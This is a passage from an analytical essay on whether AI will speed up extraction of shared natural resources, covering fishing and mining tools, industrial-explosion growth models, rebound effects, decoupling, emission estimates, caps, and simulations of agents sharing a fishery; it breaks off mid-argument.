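Mining companies use AI programs to search geophysical surveys for anomalies that may mark an ore deposit. Renewable Watch's *Energy and AI* (2025), a digest of an IEA report, explains that this lowers costs and lets geologists take fewer samples, and that self-driving trucks can work for more of the day. Companies hope for the same on the deep seabed, where every survey needs a ship. These descriptions of the tools don't show how many more deposits miners find with them.

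Tuna fishing shows harvesting productivity more directly. Tuna gather under floating objects, so crews set rafts adrift with buoys attached. Each buoy has an echo sounder and sends the ship its position and a rough measure of the fish below by satellite. Machine-learning models trained on past catches can convert the echoes into an estimate in tonnes, so the skipper can sail straight to the raft with the most fish. The rafts also keep catches up when tuna are scarce, much as crowding did for the spawning cod at Lofoten. Yet most tuna stocks are in sustainable condition, and the regional organisations that manage them limit how many buoys a vessel may follow.

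### Harmful uses and the 10–20% figure

People who debate AI and the environment mostly discuss the electricity, water and hardware that AI consumes or the environmental problems it might help to solve. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out the harm people do by using AI. The paper distinguishes between the AI system itself, which has a footprint from manufacture to disposal, and its applications, which can reduce or increase environmental damage. It calls the applications that increase damage "AI against sustainability". Some increase it directly, for example by finding more oil. Others do so through the wider economy, for example when a cheaper process leads people to buy more of the product.

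They mainly argue that damaging industries can use efficiency gains just as well as beneficial industries can. Consistent with this, the IEA found that about 1% of energy patents refer to AI as part of the invention, and that the share is similar for fossil fuels and clean energy. Investment may be less balanced, since Kunkel and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022.

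Sorting AI applications into helpful and harmful ones works better for oil than for fish. Cheaper oil adds to emissions unless a carbon price or cap restrains them, whoever owns the field. A tuna buoy speeds up depletion under open access but saves fuel under an enforced quota, so a regulator can't classify it without knowing how the fishery is managed.

Kunkel and colleagues write that industry analysis suggests AI and digitalisation can cut the costs of finding and producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%. They cite the IEA's *Digitalisation and Energy*, which came out in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In slides on that report, the IEA (2017) wrote that digital technologies "could decrease production costs by 10-20%". The trade publication UGcenter lists these technologies as better reservoir modelling, advanced processing of seismic data, and sensors.

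The figure is a nine-year-old projection for digital technology in general, not a measurement of AI's effect. Ben Naceur (2017), in *Enhancing IEA Efforts on Digitalization*, quoted another estimate, from the oil company BP, which expected digital technology to cut costs by 13% and raise production by 4% by 2050. Oil IT Journal's *IEA study on 'Digitalization and energy'* dismissed the IEA's 2017 report as a collection of "observations and imaginings".

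Even at face value, the saving is modest. If a tonne of cod cost 10 to 20% less to catch, harvesting productivity would be 11 to 25% higher. At the 2% a year that Palomares and Pauly found, fleets make that much progress in about 5 to 11 years anyway. The IEA also expected digital technology to make about 5% more oil and gas technically recoverable, which would make extraction greater in total as well as cheaper. A later breakdown, the IEA's *Digitalization & Energy* (2018), gives a gain of 3% for three of four classes of oil and gas and 15% for the fourth.

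### When robots build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI could eventually cause an "industrial explosion". In their scenario, AI first directs human labour, so that people with little training can do skilled work and factories waste less of their workers' time. Then robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. The size of the workforce no longer depends on the number of people, and production keeps multiplying until materials, energy or land run short.

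In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast AI could raise the capacity to extract resources. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, could also operate robots, because people have controlled capable machines remotely since the 1940s and only an AI to replace the human operator was missing. A robot that costs \$30,000 and replaces labour worth \$30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in about six weeks.

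He then asks how quickly an economy of such machines could copy itself. His longer post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Let $x$ be the list of what every industry produces in a year. Some of it goes into other products as materials ($Mx$), some replaces worn-out equipment ($Dx$), and the rest becomes new equipment. If each unit of yearly output needs a stock of equipment $B$, and everything grows at the rate $g$, then

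$$x = Mx + Dx + gBx.$$

The highest $g$ that satisfies this equation is the fastest the economy can grow when nobody consumes anything. With a single industry, $g=(1-M-D)/B$. If a dollar of output used up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and needed 70 cents' worth of equipment, $g$ would be 0.57 a year, and output would double in about 1.2 years.

The table gives Binder's results as he adds more realistic assumptions. In the right-hand columns, plants run day and night, with breaks for maintenance.

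| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate, plants used as now | Doubling time | Growth rate, plants run day and night | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
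| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These rates apply to an economy that already consists largely of heavy industry. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them, so Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

### What the textbook growth model adds

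Machines already make machines, but growth from investment alone fades if the number of workers stays the same. In a textbook growth model, machines earn about a third of national income and workers earn the rest. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 26%, because $2^{1/3}$ is about 1.26. Each further doubling raises output by another 26% but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

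Robots that can do any job remove this limit, because doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and so doubles output. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, surveyed models of this kind of automation and conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone, they find.

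A fixed natural resource brings back diminishing returns. Suppose land, minerals and other natural inputs earn 5% of income and their supply can't grow. Doubling the machines raises output by 93% instead of 100%, which barely matters. But this calculation assumes that machines can always replace a little more of the resource. If they can't, the resource becomes more expensive and takes a growing share of income, until its scarcity does slow growth.

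Binder tests this for mining, which makes up only about 1% of US output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital per tonne, growth with plants running day and night would fall from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. The same increase for oil and gas would cut growth much further, to 0.41. Quadrupling the stock of factories and equipment would also use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that switched to solar power or nuclear plants would grow at 0.45 to 0.50.

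Binder cites cheap minerals to answer the objection that resources would run out, but they are bad news for stewardship. The cod in the bay survive under open access because fishing a thin stock doesn't pay. An automated economy that could pay many times today's price for copper and keep growing would dig up thin deposits too, and scarcity would stop the mining only after far more damage.

### What could slow it down

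Most economists do not expect such rapid growth. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, and that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen. That seems fair, but it also means that rapid growth depends heavily on full automation. If robots remain clumsy at plumbing, repairing pumps and sorting fish, the supply of human workers will still limit growth, as in textbook models. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed. This assumes that displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks.

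Robots might also cost more than Binder expects. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. Output would still double in a year and a half, so his broad conclusion holds, but robots and chips are a bigger uncertainty than he suggests when he writes that such an increase would make no significant difference. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and a bottleneck of that kind can easily go unnoticed in a table of 398 industries, where it is counted as part of a larger industry.

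Construction delays hold back growth more when the economy doubles every year. Binder assumes that building materials wait six months on average before they become useful, which corresponds to about a year of construction. If they waited two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to a little under 0.5. That is still fast, but a new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and much of that time goes to surveys, permits and disputes with neighbours. Robots can speed up the building work but not the lawsuits. Governments could drop survey and permit requirements to speed up growth, but permits often protect the surrounding rivers and forests. The fastest growth rates may therefore be possible only where governments have already weakened these protections.

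New technologies have also been slow to spread. The IEA found that energy technologies, from air conditioning to solar panels, took an average of more than 30 years to go from invention to a first commercial product, and another 20 to reach mass adoption. Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and that a delay of a few years would not stop the explosion. But even that delay could be valuable for a resource whose users need those years to agree on limits.

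### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI could also become much more capable by improving itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. Better AI speeds up research on algorithms, which in turn improves AI. This process sustains itself only if each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

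They express this as a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1. One is the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They put it at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. Another is how much AI capabilities improve as algorithms become more efficient. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, they estimate a gain of 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The last number, $e$, is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one more point on the index. The condition is therefore

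$$1\times e\times 6.5>1,$$

which requires $e$ to be greater than about 0.15. In other words, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is 9% a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, researchers had no firm evidence that AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, which makes the product about 0.56. The engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive over the same period to meet the condition.

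Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own work. That would put the true product even further below 1. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtful usefulness to constant use, so the latest models may well contribute more for each point. The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to 2026, but it can't rule one out in 2027.

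Binder's industrial explosion doesn't need this loop, since he assumes that technology stops improving once robots can do human work. A weak loop would delay the arrival of AI that can do such work, and even a strong one might not help with physical work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from "broad" ones that raise output in the rest of the economy. They expect rapid gains first in software, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't quickly check work done on deck in heavy weather, so AI research could speed up for years before anyone noticed a difference in the bay.

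### From thirty years to three

The UN's International Resource Panel estimates that extraction of materials, including crops, timber, fossil fuels, metals, sand and gravel, has grown by a little over 2% a year since 1970. At that rate, extraction doubles about every 30 years. Economic output has doubled faster. World output in 2019 was twice that of 2000, according to a report on long-run growth by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, where Binder works).

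Binder's doubling times for physical output range from about one to three years once he includes construction delays and consumption. If extraction kept pace with physical output, it would double 10 to 25 times as fast as it does now. Electricity quadruples in six years on his path, while extraction would take about 60 years to quadruple at its present growth rate.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that users of a resource need fifteen years to agree on a limit. At the present rate, extraction would grow by about 40% in that time. If it instead doubled every three years, it would grow 32-fold. No wild fish stock could supply such growth, nor could most rivers or forests, so extraction from them would hit a physical limit well before the fifteen years were over.

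These comparisons describe what would be physically possible in an economy that doesn't yet exist. There is no good evidence that companies' current use of AI has made total extraction grow faster. The amplification claim means very different things depending on whether people have in mind a one-off saving of 10 to 20% or a doubling every three years.

### Extraction compared with other production

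Faster growth everywhere need not deplete the bay. Under open access, the stock settles at $w/(pa)$. At a given price $p$, AI therefore lowers the stock only if it raises harvesting productivity $a$ by a larger proportion than it raises earnings elsewhere, $w$.

At present, AI probably helps office work more than fishing. If it raised harvesting productivity by a quarter and doubled what a deckhand could earn ashore, and fish prices stayed the same, the fish stock would settle 60% higher than before. A quarter is the upper end of what the old IEA projection would imply for fishing.

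An industrial explosion would favour the extraction of metals. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, primary metals make up 11 times their present share of output, machinery 16 times and construction about 4 times. If the economy reached that mix by the time it had quadrupled, metal production would be 44 times what it is today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change. Part of the metal would also come from scrap. Few people would choose an economy that existed only to build more of itself, although rival countries might push one another towards it. Even so, an economy that invests most of its output needs far more metal than one that spends most of it on services such as haircuts and schooling.

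Most ore has an owner, so mining it doesn't in itself deplete a shared resource. But mining does strain the shared resources around it, such as the river that carries its waste, the aquifer it draws on and the atmosphere that takes in its emissions. An industrial boom would strain these early.

While machines are scarce, high returns elsewhere could keep autonomous boats off the water. Suppose a boat costs \$1 million and loses a tenth of its value each year. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, the boat has to bring in \$150,000 a year above its running costs. If they can earn 59% on machines elsewhere, Binder's growth rate with construction delays, the boat has to bring in \$690,000.

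That protection would fade as machines became plentiful. Robots could build more boats but couldn't make more wild cod, so the price of a cod would rise relative to the price of a boat. If the yearly cost of keeping a boat at sea fell to a quarter of its present level relative to the price of fish, an open-access stock would settle at a quarter of its present size, even with no improvement in fish-finding. The cod would be safer if people switched to food that machines could produce in any quantity, such as farmed fish.

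## Whether efficiency and substitution reduce total use

Farmed fish could help the cod in the bay by lowering the price of wild fish. Under open access, halving that price doubles the stock, which offsets the effect of one doubling in harvesting productivity. Optimists hope that AI will find many such substitutes for scarce resources and get more out of each tonne that people still use. But people may respond to greater efficiency by using more, and a substitute may add to the old supply without replacing it. In a 2019 study, Stefano Longo and colleagues compared national records of fish farming and fishing and found that farmed fish had mostly supplemented the wild catch instead of replacing it.

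### How a saving leads to more use

Suppose a new engine goes twice as far on a litre of fuel. If people drove as much as before, they would use half the fuel. But each kilometre now costs less, so they drive more. The rebound effect is the part of the expected saving that they lose this way:

$$\text{rebound}=1-\frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}.$$

At a rebound of 100%, people save nothing. Above 100%, they use more fuel than before, which economists call backfire.

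The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, $e$, which measures how strongly people respond to the price of the service, in this case driving. If $e$ is 0.5, a price cut of 1% leads to about 0.5% more driving. Suppose fuel is the whole cost of driving. Doubling efficiency then halves the price of a kilometre, so people drive $2^e$ times as far. They need half as much fuel for each kilometre, so their fuel use changes by a factor of

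$$\frac{2^e}{2}=2^{e-1}.$$

With $e=0.5$, fuel use falls by 29% instead of 50%, a rebound of 41%. With $e=1.3$, it rises by 23%, a rebound of 146%.

Fuel is seldom the whole cost of driving. If it makes up a quarter, doubling fuel efficiency lowers the cost of a kilometre by only 12.5%. Even with an elasticity of $e=1.3$, people then drive 19% further and use 41% less fuel. Backfire, where total fuel use rises, would need an elasticity above 5, which is very unusual.

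However, AI could also cut the other three quarters of the cost. Suppose self-driving vans halve the price of a delivery but save only 10% of the fuel. With $e=0.5$, deliveries rise by 41% and fuel use rises by 27%. Most of this increase comes from saving labour, so it isn't rebound in the strict sense, and studies of better engines and boilers don't measure it. Their results may therefore make AI look safer than it is.

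### From Jevons's coal to Kansas groundwater

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run short of cheap coal and rejected the hope that more efficient engines would make it last. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption". In his best example, Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron by more than two thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

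Iron output must therefore have grown about thirtyfold. Cheaper smelting could explain all of that growth only if demand had an elasticity of about 3, even if coal had been the whole cost of iron. Railways needed far more iron in those years anyway, and Scotland had rich new ores. Jevons showed that efficiency and total use can rise together, but he did not show how much coal the ironworks would have burned without the efficiency gains.

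Lorna Greening, David Greene and Carmen Difiglio surveyed American research in 2000 and found that increased use offset 10 to 30% of the energy savings expected from more efficient home heating and driving, 5 to 12% for home lighting, and 0 to 50% for air conditioning. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender later estimated that this rebound was 22% in the long run for American drivers between 1966 and 2001, but only 11% for the last five years of that period. As drivers grew richer, they paid less attention to the cost of fuel.

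These figures cover only extra use of the same service. People also spend the money they save on other things, and cheaper energy services help the whole economy grow. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues argued in 2013 that the full rebound is at most 60%. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that it may exceed 50%, while Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern put it near 100% for the United States. Researchers can't observe how much energy an economy would have used without the efficiency gains, so these wider estimates depend heavily on their models. Rebound clearly offsets part of most savings, but the evidence that it usually offsets all of them is weak.

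One of the clearest cases of backfire involves a shared resource, the groundwater under western Kansas. The government subsidised sprinkler nozzles that waste less water. Lisa Pfeiffer and C.-Y. Cynthia Lin found in 2014 that farmers who switched to them pumped more groundwater, partly because they planted crops that need more water. Wasteful irrigation also lets some water seep back into the ground, so farmers who switch may take more from the aquifer on balance even if they pump the same amount.

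### Rebound in the use of AI

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue that debates about AI's environmental effects focus mostly on the energy and materials that AI uses directly. They call for more attention to how AI changes what people buy and do. For example, new AI features may lead people to replace phones that still work, and a household robot may free up time that its owner spends on shopping or travel. The indirect effects can also be good. Technology companies sign long-term contracts for renewable electricity, which help developers build more generating capacity.

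Luccioni and colleagues' main evidence of direct rebound is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although AI hardware had become more efficient. This shows that demand grew, but nobody knows how many processors Nvidia would have sold without the improvement. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample from Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who point out that predictions of runaway energy use during the dot-com boom were wrong. Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that data centres did 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 with only 6% more electricity.

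AI has not followed that precedent so far. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. More people used AI, and many moved on to video and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

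Measurements don't yet justify calling rebound one of the best-supported ways in which AI harms the environment, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) does. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) models AI's effect on energy use in commerce, industry and transport. It notes that no AI-specific rebound estimates exist for these sectors, so it assumes a demand response about four times as large in industry and transport as in commerce.

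The closest real-world data come from cloud computing. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and later estimates of about 0.5 and of 0.63 to 0.94. Of these, only the 2013 figure is high enough for backfire, and only if electricity were nearly the whole cost of computing. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives 1.42 for the use of AI models, but this figure comes from a simulation and mainly reflects the simulation's design.

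An elasticity also measures how people respond when the same product gets cheaper, but AI is improving too. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times as efficient, companies would put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use. This seems plausible because a hard research problem can use almost any amount of computing, whereas a household needs only so much heat.

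### Does wealth bring resource use down?

The economist Julian Simon gave the classic argument for substitution in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He argued that when a material runs short, its higher price leads people to find more of it, waste less and invent alternatives. In 1980, he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper after ten years, allowing for inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid him \$576. But Simon was somewhat lucky with the decade, since Ehrlich would have won over most other ten-year periods in the twentieth century.

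Simon's mechanism depends on prices and ownership. A company that owns copper ore can leave it in the ground if it expects a shortage. A crew fishing in an open-access bay can't save cod for later, because another crew will catch them. As the fish become scarce, their price rises, which encourages more fishing and reduces the stock further. Use of the atmosphere is mostly unpriced.

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, argues in *More from Less* (2019) that the United States has passed its peak use of steel, copper, fertiliser, timber and many other materials while its economy has kept growing. He credits competition, which gives companies a reason to save materials, and computers, which help them do it. AI should help them save more. But the American figures leave out the steel inside imported cars and other finished goods. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues counted the raw materials behind everything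 that countries consume, and found in 2015 that rich countries had separated economic growth from material use much less than their domestic figures suggest. McAfee does not trust markets to deal with pollution or protect species, and wants governments to do it.

World totals, which imports do not distort, have kept rising. Population growth explains only part of the increase, since the International Resource Panel estimates that extraction per person rose from about 23 kilograms a day in 1970 to 39 in 2024. *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) examined 57 materials and products and found no case in which technical progress had reduced total use. Use fell for a few materials, but most were toxic ones such as asbestos, which governments had restricted.

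Pollution has a better record. In the early 1990s, the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that several kinds of air and river pollution rise with income in poor countries and fall in richer ones. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. They usually test for it by fitting

$$\ln E=\alpha+\beta_1\ln Y+\beta_2(\ln Y)^2,$$

where $E$ is pollution per person and $Y$ is income per person. If $\beta_1$ is positive and $\beta_2$ negative, pollution peaks at an income of

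$$Y^*=\exp\left(-\frac{\beta_1}{2\beta_2}\right).$$

Grossman and Krueger found that most pollutants rise and then fall as a country grows richer, peaking before income per person reaches \$8,000 in 1985 prices, or roughly \$24,000 today. This pattern fits smoke and sulphur better than carbon dioxide. People who breathe smoke can vote for cleaner air, but most of the harm from a country's carbon dioxide falls on people elsewhere and in the future. Grossman and Krueger warned that the fall was not automatic, and thought that richer citizens had demanded stricter rules.

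If higher income alone brought pollution down, rapid growth from AI would help. A country that grew three times as fast would pass its pollution peak in a third of the time and emit a third as much before then. But if pollution falls because of laws that take thirty years to pass, a country that grows faster will pollute far more before those laws are in place.

### Decoupling at ordinary and extraordinary growth rates

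Decoupling is relative when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when it falls while output grows. Some countries have achieved absolute decoupling from carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that at least 18 countries had cut their emissions for more than ten years, even counting carbon dioxide from making their imports. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that 11 of 36 rich countries had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019. At the rates they had reached, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. This assumes that the cuts never speed up, which is pessimistic given how much cheaper solar power and batteries have become.

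Faster growth makes decoupling harder. If output grows by 3% a year, resource use per dollar of output must fall by about 3% a year just to keep total use level. If output grows by 20% a year, the top of the range that Amodei hopes for, resource use per dollar must fall by about 17% a year. Energy use per dollar of world output has been falling by only about 1 to 2% a year. AI could speed up efficiency research too, but research can't lower the minimum energy that chemistry requires to turn ore into iron.

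In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make this the centre of their case against developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth. As post-growth economists, they think rich countries should aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits and stop pursuing growth for its own sake. They argue that if AI led to explosive growth, the scale of production would outweigh any gain in efficiency. They propose capping resource use, including AI's use of energy and computing, and taxing companies for the environmental damage they cause.

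The argument is convincing for growth of 20% a year, but at 2 or 3% whether it holds depends on the resource, as the countries with falling emissions show. O'Neill and colleagues say that people already have the technology to stop climate change and that politics prevents them from using it. That supports their call for caps but weakens the case for their broader programme. Governments that can't pass a carbon tax are unlikely to give up economic growth, and an enforced cap would protect the resource whether or not the economy grew.

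### Estimates of AI's effect on emissions

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut yearly greenhouse gas emissions in three sectors by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. They compare this with the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes they expect data centres to add.

| Sector | What AI is assumed to achieve by 2035 | Yearly saving, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
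| Electricity | Up to 20% more output from solar and wind plants | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins reach 18–33% of the market, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–1.6 |
| Meat and dairy, highly ambitious case | Alternative proteins reach 27–50% | 1.7–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys, and an electric share 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

For food and electric cars, Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each product would be with and without AI. They then used the adoption curves of earlier technologies to turn the ratings into market shares. The result therefore depends on their judgement of how much AI would improve each rating. In the highest estimate, more than half of the saving comes from alternative proteins, which would have to match meat and dairy on cost in every category. The electricity figure also looks optimistic,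 because AI can't increase the amount of wind, and in most countries grid operators waste only a few per cent of solar and wind power.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reached a lower figure, partly because it left out food and any new discoveries. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if they were widely adopted. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that this is about 5% of energy-related emissions. But the IEA sees no momentum towards wide adoption, and says the effect could be marginal without it. It also warns that rebound could cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw people away from public transport.

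Neither estimate subtracts rebound, but it is easy to work out how much would wipe out the benefit. If AI saves $S$ tonnes before rebound and data centres emit $D$, the net effect is zero when

$$\text{rebound}=1-\frac{D}{S}.$$

For the lowest saving and highest data-centre emissions in Stern and colleagues' ranges, a rebound of 50% would cancel the net reduction in emissions. The IEA's saving is four times data-centre emissions in its base case and three times in its fastest-growth case, so the rebound would have to reach 75% and 67% respectively. Most measured direct rebounds are below these thresholds, but some economy-wide estimates are above them. Slow adoption would also reduce the savings. If only a quarter of the hoped-for savings were achieved, they would just offset data-centre emissions in the IEA's base case.

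AI may also increase energy use by making people richer. In 2026, the IEA estimated that growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. Well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption by then if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. The two effects could roughly cancel, although the percentages have slightly different bases. The agency expects AI to boost mainly office-based services in rich countries, so its estimate is of little use for predicting energy demand in an industrial explosion. It also finds that energy policy and technology affect energy demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

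### What people can replace in time

A substitute protects a resource only if people adopt it before the damage becomes permanent. Metals are the easiest case. Aluminium can replace copper in power lines, glass fibre has replaced it in telephone cables, and many electric cars now use batteries without cobalt. If a substitute arrives late, the metal costs more for some years. AI could shorten the search for substitutes. Stern and colleagues mention that a Google DeepMind system has identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, though most of the work of turning a structure into a usable material remains.

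Fuels also have substitutes, but switching to them can take a long time. Jevons considered the alternatives to coal and thought none of them adequate. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, 159 years after his book. Replacement fuels do not remove the carbon dioxide that burning coal has already released.

A substitute can also arrive in time but fail to protect the resource. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps from the 1860s, and American whaling declined. Then faster ships and explosive harpoons made whales cheaper to catch, and chemists learned to turn whale oil into margarine. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, far more than in the nineteenth. Most commercial whaling ended only after an international moratorium took effect in 1986.

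Aquifers are harder to replace than metals. Cities near the sea can use desalinated water, which costs roughly 50 cents a cubic metre at the best plants. Farmers need roughly a cubic metre to grow a kilogram of wheat, which sells for about 20 to 25 cents, so desalinated water would cost about twice what the crop sells for. Cheap energy from an AI boom would narrow the gap, although the plants and pipelines would still cost money. Some aquifers need centuries to refill, and others permanently lose storage space when the emptied ground compacts.

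Species and a stable climate have no real substitutes. Farmed fish can replace cod as food for people, but not as prey for seals and larger fish. Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but so far only in tiny amounts and at hundreds of dollars a tonne, and they can't restore a melted ice sheet. For these resources, a substitute has to come early enough to prevent the loss.

### What an enforced cap does

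An enforced cap limits total use however strongly people respond to lower prices. In the earlier example of an engine that doubles efficiency, with fuel as the whole cost and $e=1.3$, drivers who used 100 litres now use 123 if there is no cap. If the government issues permits for only 100 litres, drivers compete for them until a litre of fuel and its permit together cost about 17% more than the fuel did before. At that price they want exactly 100 litres. Because the engine is twice as efficient, they still drive twice as far as they used to on the same amount of fuel.

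With $e=0.5$, drivers would use only 71 litres, so the cap of 100 would have no effect. The government could then lower the cap to 71 with little harm to anyone, which would stop later growth from using up the saving. A fixed tax gives less certainty, because fuel use can rise again as people get richer or driving gets cheaper.

Kansas farmers have tried limits on pumping as well as better nozzles. In 2013, irrigators in part of Sheridan and Thomas counties, in northwest Kansas, accepted a binding five-year limit. Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks found in 2018 that these irrigators had cut their water use by 26%, mostly by putting less water on the same crops.

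A cap protects a shared resource only if it covers enough of the users. The European Union sets a falling cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry. By 2024 these emitted about half as much as in 2005, partly because wind and solar power had become cheaper. But steelworks in countries without a cap emit into the same atmosphere.

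## Whether more capable agents share a resource better

Where no authority can impose a cap, the users of a resource have to agree on one and keep to it. AI might help them do this by giving each crew a good model of the bay, so that it knows how much fishing the cod stock can sustain and sees that restraint is better in the long run. But a crew that understands the bay perfectly may still take the extra tonne, because the other nineteen crews bear most of the loss. Smarter users should do better if overuse comes from misjudging the resource, but if it comes from conflicting interests, they may simply pursue those interests with more skill.

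### Twenty-five agents and one best choice

Das (2021) argues in *Consequences of Optimality* that people's limited ability to find the best option protects shared resources. For example, cooks who each know only a few recipes will use many different ingredients between them. Once they all discover the tastiest pizza, they want the same five ingredients, which run out.

In Das's simulation, 25 agents each choose from the same ten items. Every item has a weight and a value, and each agent tries to pack the most value into a sack that holds half the total weight. It searches by recombining and altering its earlier selections over 2,000 rounds. In each round, every item an agent packs uses some of a matching resource. When all the agents keep searching until they find the best selection, the most-used resource runs out after about 1,600 rounds. When some agents compute faster, it runs out after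 about 1,200. When most agents settle for a good selection rather than the best, no resource runs out.

An agent can take only as much as it can carry, however capable it is. More capable agents deplete a resource because they all take the same things, even if they take no more in total.

The agents don't communicate, pay prices or follow rules, and the resources don't grow back. The agents also don't learn from scarcity, which matters a great deal because they could easily switch items. Based on the weights and values Das lists, an agent could replace the heaviest item in the best selection with one outside it and lose only 2% of the value, so a small price rise would make a clever agent switch. The simulation therefore shows that better optimisation brings the same damage sooner if nobody reacts to it.

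Agents that do react can behave differently. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) let simulated agents learn from their own harvests. The agents first ran the resource down as they became better at harvesting. It recovered after they learned to keep one another away from it.

### A lake that five agents share

Language models can also talk, which makes them more like Ostrom's villagers. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of three games in which copies of a model share a resource. In the fishery game, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain,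 the stock collapses. The other games use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories that pollute a river. A run lasts twelve months, and the survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end.

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate across the three games, at 53%. Claude 3 Opus reached 47%, GPT-4 Turbo 40%, Qwen-110B 20% and GPT-4 7%. No other model in the main results ever kept the resource going for a year, and most of the weaker ones exhausted it in the first month or two.

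Selfishness alone doesn't explain these failures. Suppose $N$ agents share the lake and all but one take an equal part of the 50 tons. If the last agent does the same, it catches $600/N$ tons over the year. If it grabs everything the others leave in the first month, it gets $50+50/N$ tons and the fishery is finished. Restraint pays better when

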